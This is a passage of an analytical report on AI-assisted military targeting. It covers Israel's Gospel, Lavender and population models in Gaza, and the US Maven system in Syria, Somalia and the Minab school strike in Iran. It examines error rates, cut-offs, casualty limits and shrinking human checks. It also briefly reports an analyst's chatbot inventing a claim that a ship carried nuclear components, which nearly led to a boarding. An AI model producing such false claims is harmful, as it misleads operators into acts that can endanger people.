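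Calibrating estimates for each type of building would take far more visits, many to places too dangerous to reach. The military's forms are also an obstacle. Khan found that they had no boxes for the factors behind a fatal error, and McNerney and colleagues recommended better shared storage for such data. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, has reduced harm or improved accuracy.

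### Telling a copied fault from a new one

When a model gives a bad answer, an auditor needs to know whether it reproduced a flawed rule or distorted a sound one, because retraining can't fix a rule that is wrong in the manual. To find out, the auditor can compare four figures for each type of attack, which in this invented example are average numbers of civilian casualties.

| Type of attack | Manual's estimate | Training records | Model's prediction | Found on the ground |
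|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In type 1, the model reproduces a flaw in the manual, such as a density table that omits displaced families. In type 2, the manual is right, but the records are missing two-thirds of the casualties. In type 3, the manual and the records are both right, so the auditor should look for a poor proxy, a badly chosen loss or stale inputs. In type 4, the model improves on the manual.

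A developer who only compares the predictions with the training records will find a perfect match in types 1, 2 and 4. The other two columns take more work to fill in, because trained analysts must apply the written method without knowing the model's answer, and investigators must go to the sites. The auditor also needs many attacks of each type, since a strike can by chance hurt 9 people even when 3 was a sound estimate.

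To test identification, the auditor can change one fact in a file and see whether the score changes. Replacing a prepaid phone with a contract phone should make little difference where both are common among civilians. Moving the last report from yesterday to six months ago should lower the score. If the headquarters asks for twice as many names, nobody's classification should change. The auditor can also run the model on old proposals that commanders refused. If it approves most of them, it may have learned only from the approvals.

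Analysts should assess the same altered files. If they also become more suspicious of a man because of his prepaid phone, the model has copied their habit, which may itself depart from the manual. In the case of the motorcyclists, a model that flagged men for riding in formation would match the analysts' judgment but fall short of "reasonable certainty".

Sometimes the fault is in a list that people maintain. In February 2017 the US military struck a hospital in Mosul, killing four civilians and injuring six. It had taken the hospital off the no-strike list because it believed civilians had left the area, though analysts had seen images of children at the hospital the week before the strike. Software that checked the list correctly would not have flagged the strike, and an auditor who tested only the software would have found nothing wrong.

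Proportionality is harder to audit because military manuals often don't state how much harm is acceptable for a given advantage. An auditor can work out, for example, that a model accepts up to two expected casualties per point of advantage, and can test whether it rejects the clearly excessive attacks that manuals describe. In less clear cases, nobody can say that the model's ratio distorts the rule unless the state has written down what it would accept.

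## What did Israel's targeting systems in Gaza do with certainty and casualty limits?

After Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) bombed Gaza faster than analysts could find targets by their usual methods. Ben Daniel (2026) reports in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the army, by its own count, attacked 15,000 targets within 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The army soon ran out of targets that analysts had vetted before the war, and it used software to find more.

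Nearly everything public about that software comes from anonymous soldiers or from the IDF, which contradicts them. Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. *‘The machine did it coldly’* (AI Incident Database, 2024), a reprinted Guardian article, reports the same six officers' testimony, so the two reports are not independent evidence. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for an investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, and The New York Times published its own findings in December 2024.

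These reports describe four tools, each serving a different step.

| Tool | Reported output | Step it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel (in Hebrew, Habsora) | Buildings and other structures to consider attacking | Identifying military objectives |
| Lavender | A rating of how likely each person is to be a militant | Identifying people as targets |
| Where's Daddy? | An alert when a tracked person arrives somewhere, often home | Finding the person |
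| Population model | The number of residents still in a building | Casualty estimate |

### Gospel and the supply of buildings

Gospel combines intercepted communications, satellite images and other data, and suggests structures for an analyst to examine. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and the machine produced 100 a day. The IDF announced in November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, according to the Washington Post.

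The Post also found that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. Without knowing the source, a commander can't tell whether two reports are independent or whether anyone has checked the software's output.

Some doubts about Gospel concern the kinds of target it produces rather than its accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the categories that media reports attribute to it, including tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army reportedly attacked to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Putting pressure on civilians is not a military advantage, so a building attacked only for that reason does not meet the definition in Article 52, however well the software recognises such buildings.

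### Lavender's ratings and the cut-off

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then searched for them in surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million people. Human Rights Watch believes that the method was positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model is trained on known members and people whose status is unknown, with no confirmed civilians as examples. If so, a high rating means only that someone resembles the known members.

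Lavender's ratings therefore depend heavily on who is chosen as an example of a known member. A source who had worked with the team that trained the system told Abraham that its examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If civil defence workers are among the examples, calling patterns like theirs will raise the ratings of both civil defence workers and other civilians.

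Officers then chose the rating at which a person became a potential target. The list peaked at 37,000 names, but a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. On days without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The cut-off followed demand, as it did in the British police searches, but here the consequence of a false match was a bombed house.

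### What the 90% figure covers

About two weeks into the war, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists, according to Abraham.

If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Because civilians greatly outnumber militants, wrongly listing just 0.16% of civilians would be enough to make one name in ten wrong.

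The true share may have been higher. The check measured affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks, so it could count a civilian as a correct result. It also tested the list at only one cut-off. If 90% of 30,000 names were right, and a lower cut-off added 7,000 names of which 60% were right, mistakes would rise from 3,000 to 5,800, but an officer who remembered the original test would still believe that 90% of the names were right.

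The size of Hamas's military wing is another reason for doubt. American and Israeli estimates before the war put it at 25,000 to 30,000, according to the Guardian, but if 90% of the list was correct, the list contained 33,300 militants. Islamic Jihad's members or a loose definition of "operative" could explain the difference.

The sources say that human checking did little to correct these errors. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, confirming from the voice that the person was a man. This check could not catch the mistake he considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The Post reports more variation, with vetting taking anywhere from three minutes to five hours. It also reports that the army began requiring one piece of human intelligence, rather than two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. Some soldiers then attacked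 without any corroboration. One person said that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but that "sometimes they cut all the work".

The army had enough staff for a longer check. According to the Post, the target centre had about 300 soldiers. If all of them had vetted names for eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 people in about fifteen days. They had other duties, so it would have taken longer in practice, but the pace commanders wanted was what prevented a longer check.

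A source who defended the short checks told Abraham that only senior commanders were worth an officer's time. This reverses the argument of Schmitt and Schauss, who would let the required certainty fall as a target's value rises. By their reasoning, strikes on junior militants required the most certainty because killing them achieved the least.

### From a name to a home

Once a name was on the list, the army had to find the person. In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, it attacked only senior militants in their homes, after a long process of confirming their identity and address. In October 2023 it decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be attacked at home. Programs such as Where's Daddy? tracked thousands of phones and alerted an officer when a listed person reached the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does this, but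 could not verify any other technical details.

An alert that a target is home may be out of date by the time of the strike. One officer described a target who was home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside. Suppose that 90% of the people named as targets are militants and that 70% of targets are still home when the bomb falls. If the two kinds of error are independent, only 63% of the strikes would hit a militant, although each system seems fairly reliable by itself.

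Attacking militants at home also increased the harm to civilians, because their families tended to be there when they arrived. An officer told Abraham that, as a result, most of the dead in such strikes were women and children. The sources say the army preferred homes because people were easier to find there. The software let the army act on this preference for thousands of people at once. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

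### How many people are still inside?

The population model supplied the casualty estimate. According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone activity in each with its prewar level. If activity suggested that half of a sector's residents had left, the model halved its occupancy estimate for every building there, so a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five.

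In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appears to be related data, which the Israeli military had published online, apparently by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Just Security points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census. Many young children also have no phone to reveal their presence. Phones also went offline for reasons unrelated to evacuation. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, the only power station had stopped, and bombing had damaged the network. A power failure would lower the estimate for every building in a sector at once.

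People who stayed also gathered in fewer houses, which an average over a sector can't show. One source told Abraham that the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time checking who was in a house before an attack.

A soldier described a version of the model to the Post. For a campaign against about 50 buildings, the software showed a green light if a building's estimated occupancy was 25% or less of normal, and the case could then go to a commander. Such a rule wrongly uses the share of residents still present, when the potential harm depends on their number. A block of flats with 200 registered residents would get a green light with 50 people still inside, while a house with 3 of its 10 residents at home would not. It is unclear whether commanders also saw the number of people. The Post reports that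 other estimates combined phone signals with drone images, so not every strike relied on this crude method.

### The reported casualty limits

The New York Times found that on 7 October 2023 Israel's military let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets even when this put as many as 20 civilians at risk, according to The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The other figures below come from Abraham and from Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser who spoke to the Post.

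| Target | When | Civilians a strike could reportedly put at risk | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior militant | 2014 | 1 | Washington Post |
| Wide range of targets | From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 | The Nightly |
| Junior militant | First week of the war | 15 | Abraham |
| Junior militant | After the first week | 5, later raised | Abraham |
| Junior militant | An early stage of the war | Up to 20 | Abraham |
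| Brigade commander | 17 October 2023 | About 300 | Abraham |
| Battalion commander | 2 December 2023 | More than 100 | Abraham |

The accounts differ on some dates and numbers, but the limits changed often enough that several could be right. The Times also reported that the army tightened its rules from November 2023, in part by halving the number of civilians that some strikes were allowed to put at risk.

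An American casualty limit determined who had to approve an attack, and commanders still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. Abraham's sources say that for junior militants, the Israeli limit replaced that judgement. One officer said "the principle of proportionality did not exist". Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that no one can set a limit for a whole category of targets and call every strike within that limit lawful.

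The casualty limits rose with the target's rank, so they resembled the sliding limit discussed earlier and had the same weakness when evidence was uncertain. The largest reported limit was for the 17 October strike on the brigade commander Ayman Nofal, although a source said the army had located him only imprecisely. The strike killed him and destroyed 16 to 18 houses, according to residents of the refugee camp.

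Lower limits restrained the army. B. complained that a limit of 5 made attacks very difficult, because a strike could not go ahead if the whole family was home. But limiting the casualties from each strike could not cap the total across all strikes. Applied to all 37,000 names, a limit of 15 would allow 555,000 civilian casualties, about a quarter of Gaza's population, and even a limit of 5 would allow 185,000. These are theoretical ceilings, and the army did not attack everyone on the list. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, a small fraction of the thousands of targets attacked. According to the Times, the military had a cumulative limit on the number of civilians that all its strikes could endanger in a day, but removed it.

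### The Israeli military's account

The fullest official response is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the IDF (2024) last updated in October 2026. It rejects as "completely false" the claims that AI systems select targets autonomously and that the army uses the systems to strike targets in violation of international law.

In this account, both tools only help analysts find and compare intelligence that the army already holds. Habsora suggests physical objects that may have military links. An analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Lavender is a general-purpose database that connects information about members of armed groups. The army says that it regularly updates the database, that the database is not a list of people eligible for attack, and that a person can't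 be treated as a target solely because they appear in it.

Under the IDF's procedures, intelligence officers identify targets, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering legal, humanitarian, operational and policy advice. The procedures require feasible precautions for each strike and a separate assessment of its military advantage and expected civilian harm, using all reasonably available information. They do not permit strikes by category. The IDF concludes that its targeting tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors.

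The IDF (2024) also answered The New York Times in a statement, *The IDF's Rules of Engagement at the Beginning of the Hamas-Israel War*. The IDF argues that circumstances such as the mass invasion, continuing rocket fire, the tunnels and Hamas's presence among civilians affected which precautions were feasible and how much advantage each strike offered. It says that its directives consistently required distinction, proportionality and precautions, that any further regulations only added restrictions, and that it investigates exceptional incidents. It neither confirms nor denies any particular casualty limit in the statement, but according to The Forward, it acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed.

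The military continued its denials in 2026, disputing the allegations in the documentary *NAZA*, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). The Guardian produced the film, which is named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage and contains testimony from 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff. Abraham co-directed it, so it adds witnesses but is not an independent investigation.

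Much of this account is compatible with the testimony, because written procedures can require an individual assessment that officers under pressure do not make. The one direct conflict concerns the IDF's statement to the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet in February 2023 the head of data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which ranked people and applied a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Either way, the tool is hard to reconcile with the denial, unless the army had stopped using it.

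### The case for the tools

Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a research organisation whose staff the IDF had briefed on its AI, told the Post that finding enemy capabilities faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. This could be true of rocket launchers and command posts, but it is less convincing for junior militants, whom some of the officers considered hardly worth a bomb. Mimran also thinks Western armies must adopt AI to compete with rivals such as China, but he doubts that the tools have improved the quality of decisions as much as the speed.

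B. instead argued that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grief and anger probably did distort judgement in October 2023, and they don't affect a fixed rating. But they could also affect the people who set the cut-offs and casualty limits, and the software applied those people's choices to everyone.

Just Security considers Israel's use of the population model unlawful, but it also gives the best example of how accurate statistical estimates can be. During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. A population model might likewise be more accurate than a hurried analyst. To find out, the army would have had to compare its estimates with the number of people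 killed, but Abraham's sources say it stopped doing this for junior targets to save time.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes from the available evidence that the army used the tools more for speed than for accuracy. The same ratings could have improved accuracy, for example by helping analysts choose which files to study first.

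### Human policy, model output, or both?

If the reports are right, the causes divide as follows.

| Reported fact | Cause |
|---|---|
| Junior militants became targets in their homes | Policy |
| Limits of 5, 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant | Policy |
| One human source to confirm a name, or none | Policy |
| A particular person's rating | Model, trained on examples that people chose |
| The share of residents still in a sector | Model, using phone data |
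| A list of 37,000 names | Both: the model's ratings and the officers' cut-off |
| Attacks on people listed by mistake | Both: the model's errors and the short checks |
| Which homes passed the casualty limit | Both: the model's estimate and the limit |

In an invented example, a building had 40 civilian residents before the war, and 20 remain. The model estimates 20 if the phone data are accurate, but only 10 if half of the remaining residents' phones are off.

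| Limit | Accurate estimate of 20 | Mistaken estimate of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| 15 | Not permitted | Permitted |
| 20 | Permitted | Permitted |

With a limit of 15, the model's error causes the attack. With a limit of 20, the attack would go ahead even if the model were perfect, so better software would not save anyone. A limit of 5 prevents the attack and protects the residents despite the error.

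By this test, policy accounts for most of the reported departures from doctrine. People could have adopted every policy in the table without a computer, but they could hardly have carried out the first, because the army had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and didn't know who they were. Lavender supplied enough names to make that policy practical, and the policy then left too little time to check them. Ben Daniel, who describes the war as a genocide, argues that the software also made mass bombing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions. His argument about appearances doesn't depend on his view of Israel's intent. An officer approving a strike within the limit sees only that strike's file, and the reported procedure didn't require anyone to add up the harm across files.

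### What outsiders can't check

Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the IDF used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI notes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how many of those attacks followed only a check of the person's sex. It is unclear how long the most permissive period lasted. One of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, while another said the limit of 20 civilians applied for most of the time he served. Neither the results of the 90% test nor the standard the analysts used to judge a name correct is public.

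The death toll can't fill these gaps because Gaza's health ministry, which had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, doesn't separate civilians from fighters or link deaths to the reason for a strike. The army may not be able to reconstruct the figures for junior targets from its own files either. Abraham's sources said the air force reported whether the building had been destroyed, but in most cases nobody recorded who had been inside or whether the intended target was among the dead.

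## What has Maven changed in American targeting?

The name Maven refers to two things. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that trains computer vision software to recognise objects in footage from drones and other sensors. The Maven Smart System is a platform from the American company Palantir that shows those detections alongside other intelligence on one display and helps staff assemble targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Google was the programme's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its role in AI targeting, and that Palantir took its place.

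American officials discuss Maven more openly than the Israeli army discusses Lavender. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, so its effect on civilians is as hard for outsiders to measure as Lavender's.

### From detection to a ranked list

| Step | What Maven reportedly does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Marks people and vehicles in images and video | Decide what the object is and whether it is military |
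| Combine | Puts drone, radar, satellite and written intelligence on one display | Keep the underlying databases accurate |
| Nominate and rank | Suggests coordinates, ranks targets and recommends which to strike first | Maintain the master target list and review it with lawyers |
| Approve | No reported role | Decide whether to attack |

The proportionality judgement therefore stays with the commander. Maven's ranking can still influence that judgement because it affects which proposals commanders see first. The public accounts don't explain how Maven ranks one target above another.

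The published accuracy figures for detection are modest. According to Pentagon data from 2024, quoted by Military Times, Maven was correct about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for this technology, and current models are probably better. Even a weak detector can help analysts. If analysts spot 84 of 100 objects and the software independently spots 60% of the rest, together they find about 94, though finding a vehicle doesn't establish that it is a lawful target.

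In 2024 a five-year contract extended the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, a status meant to secure its funding and extend its use across the armed forces. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could cover targets that Maven suggested or targets that staff chose years ago and only viewed in Maven.

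Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. The rate in Gaza was about 430 a day in the first five weeks of bombing.

Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was part of Maven when the war began. The same commentary cites a Washington Post report that the military used Maven and Claude to process classified intelligence, suggest coordinates and rank targets. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Central Command had compiled a list of Iranian targets over decades, so Claude may have selected many of these from sites already on file rather than discovering them. Reuters later reported that Palantir would have to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven.

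Language models also affect targeting outside Maven. In *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, Torpey (2026) mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot generated a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship.

### A vehicle in Barisha

The clearest public case of a Maven detection leading to an attack is from October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, with most of their surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

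Three men were in the vehicle. One of them, a farm labourer called Barakat, told NPR that his friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. Shabibi reports that the US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson described it in her book *Project Maven*.

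If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone then wrongly concluded that it was hostile. The commander had to decide in the middle of a raid, with little other surveillance of the road. In those conditions, a detection shows the commander that a vehicle is there but gives little evidence of whether it is hostile, and the presumption of civilian status exists for such cases. Better detection may have increased the harm, because the vehicle would presumably have driven past if no one had noticed it.

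### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Maven reached an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile American conflicts. An early version of Maven therefore went into use where mistakes were likely to attract less attention.

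In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
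| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the additional deaths came from additional strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

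The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The rates of one in seven and one in five amount to about 9 of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

Policy also changed around the time Maven arrived. In March 2017, according to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more.

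The "before" period therefore contains about fifteen months under the strict rules and nine under the looser ones, while the whole "after" period falls under the looser rules. The "after" period had about 6.4 alleged strikes a month. At that pace, the nine months from March 2017 would account for 57 of the 64 strikes in the "before" period, leaving 7 for the previous fifteen months. In that case, the policy change could explain the entire increase without any effect from Maven. Monthly counts would help test this by showing whether the increase began in the spring of 2017 or after December.

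According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars' broad criteria for counting strikes help it to catch covert American ones, but may also lead it to attribute other forces' strikes to the United States and so mislead readers about trends. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the source of the data changed partway through the "after" period.

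The official record is no better a measure. In 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in a strike in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). The command has since added a teenage boy killed in the same strike, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*.

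The comparison doesn't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but it can't show that Maven made them more dangerous either. Without the software, harm might have risen more than it did, or less. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab with Tomahawk cruise missiles. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

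The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base. Satellite images show a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

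US databases still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Officers at Central Command later created the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Torpey, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours.

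The official inquiry has moved slowly. By mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Central Command received the findings of an independent military investigation in April, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the usual review of the intelligence by mid-July. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. The most detailed account of the causes therefore comes from officials who described the unreleased review to Bloomberg.

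The UN mission published its own conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission concluded that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly, which "went beyond mere negligence". A senior American official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, but that doesn't answer the charge of recklessness, which doesn't require an intent to hit civilians.

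### Which rule failed?

The first failure was outdated data, and the other safeguards failed because they relied on the same record. That record evidently described the building as a military site, so the no-strike list did not exclude it. Positive identification also failed, because staff were confident about a site whose use had changed years earlier.

The casualty estimate was also unlikely to reveal the mistake, because it leaves out people inside a purely military building. An analyst who trusted the record would have looked for civilians near the school but not counted the pupils inside it.

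A fresh check of the site could have prevented the strike. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the compound would have been a deliberate target, which staff choose in advance, and reviewers would have rechecked the planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Former military leaders told Semafor that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

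At one hour per site, 25 people could check 1,000 sites against recent images and public maps in a forty-hour week. That is little work for targets that a command has had on file for years, which supports the UN mission's view that the United States could feasibly have done more.

### Did AI contribute?

People had labeled the school a military building long before Maven processed the file, and no published finding shows that an AI model misidentified it. Semafor's sources blame human error and say the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it already has on record.

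The officials who spoke to Bloomberg describe a less direct contribution, in which some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is unclear why they thought it would. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

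These accounts are compatible, because Maven may have processed the record as designed while its users wrongly assumed that a recommended target had been checked. Even software that ranked targets perfectly could have recommended the school, because the record described it as a naval facility.

The strike might have happened without Maven, since the site was already on file, but the software could have affected its timing. If a slower process had left the site for a later day, the school might already have closed because of the war. Officials also said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the pace of the opening assault left less time for further confirmation. Commanders set that pace, but the software made it easier to achieve.

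After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such automated checks were therefore possible, and the Minab record was probably not the only faulty one. But the functions can compare only the information they receive, so they would have missed the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had connected the two databases.

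### Fewer people to check

Civilian-harm staff might have caught the error, but none reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

The cuts removed most of the people whose job was to ask what civilians were doing at a site. At an hour per target, ten people could check 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, while one person would need almost six months. But the larger team might not have received the list in time, or might have trusted the same database, so we can't show that the cuts caused the strike.

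Turse reports that the Pentagon's main office for this work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Officials told him that the remaining staff are barred from investigating major incidents such as Minab. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon pushed him out, said it survived mostly so that the department could claim to be following the law. Bryant has an obvious grievance, but two serving defence officials confirmed the staffing figures.

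### The Pentagon's count for 2025

The Department of War's annual report is the main official measure of whether American strikes are becoming safer. In the report for 2025, the department acknowledges 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three attacks in Yemen in April.

| Attack | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 | 47 |

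The department's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in Saada, but the text below it reverses those figures. The total of 153 deaths is correct only if the table is right.

Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) puts the toll of the seven-week campaign in Yemen at 224 or more civilians, killed in at least 30 incidents. Airwars and the department mostly agree about the attacks that both have assessed. Airwars counts at least 84 deaths at the port, where the official count is 80, and initially counted three or four in Sanaa, where the official count is five. They differ mainly in how many incidents they include, as they did in the campaign against Islamic State. The department was still assessing 15 other reports from Yemen in February 2026, so its total may rise.

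All three acknowledged cases had reached the US military through Airwars. The units involved didn't visit the sites or interview witnesses because the areas were contested. They relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources.

The campaign included more than 1,000 strikes. The official record implies that about 0.3% of them harmed civilians, while Airwars' incidents suggest about 3%. Neither source can be used to measure Maven's effect. The department lists each operation's date, place and type, but not how staff found the target or whether they used Maven.

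### Speed and precision

In its public case for AI tools, the military emphasises speed. The tools can turn work that took hours or even days "into seconds", according to an official statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians and helps the United States to fight in a "responsible, precise" way. The White House said that all of the more than 13,000 targets in its count were legitimate, which can't be right if the count includes the school.

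Faster software could make attacks more precise if commanders used the time it saves for checking. Suppose a staff has 900 working hours, and each target takes an hour to prepare and half an hour to check. They can process 600 targets. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, they can spend 85 minutes checking each of those 600 targets, or keep the half-hour check and process about 1,540. The officials' account of Iran suggests that commanders used the saved time to process more targets and also shortened the checks. Maven can have this effect without changing any written rule, because somebody still has to set aside the time to verify targets, even when the rules require it.

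In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By then, more than 120 House Democrats had been waiting since March for the Pentagon to say publicly what role Maven played in Minab.

A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that materially influence target development or recommendations to attack. The policy would then cover software like Maven even when a person makes the final decision. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the autonomous weapons treaty under discussion at the United Nations in November 2026 would not cover such software, because its definition covers only single systems that both select a target and strike it.

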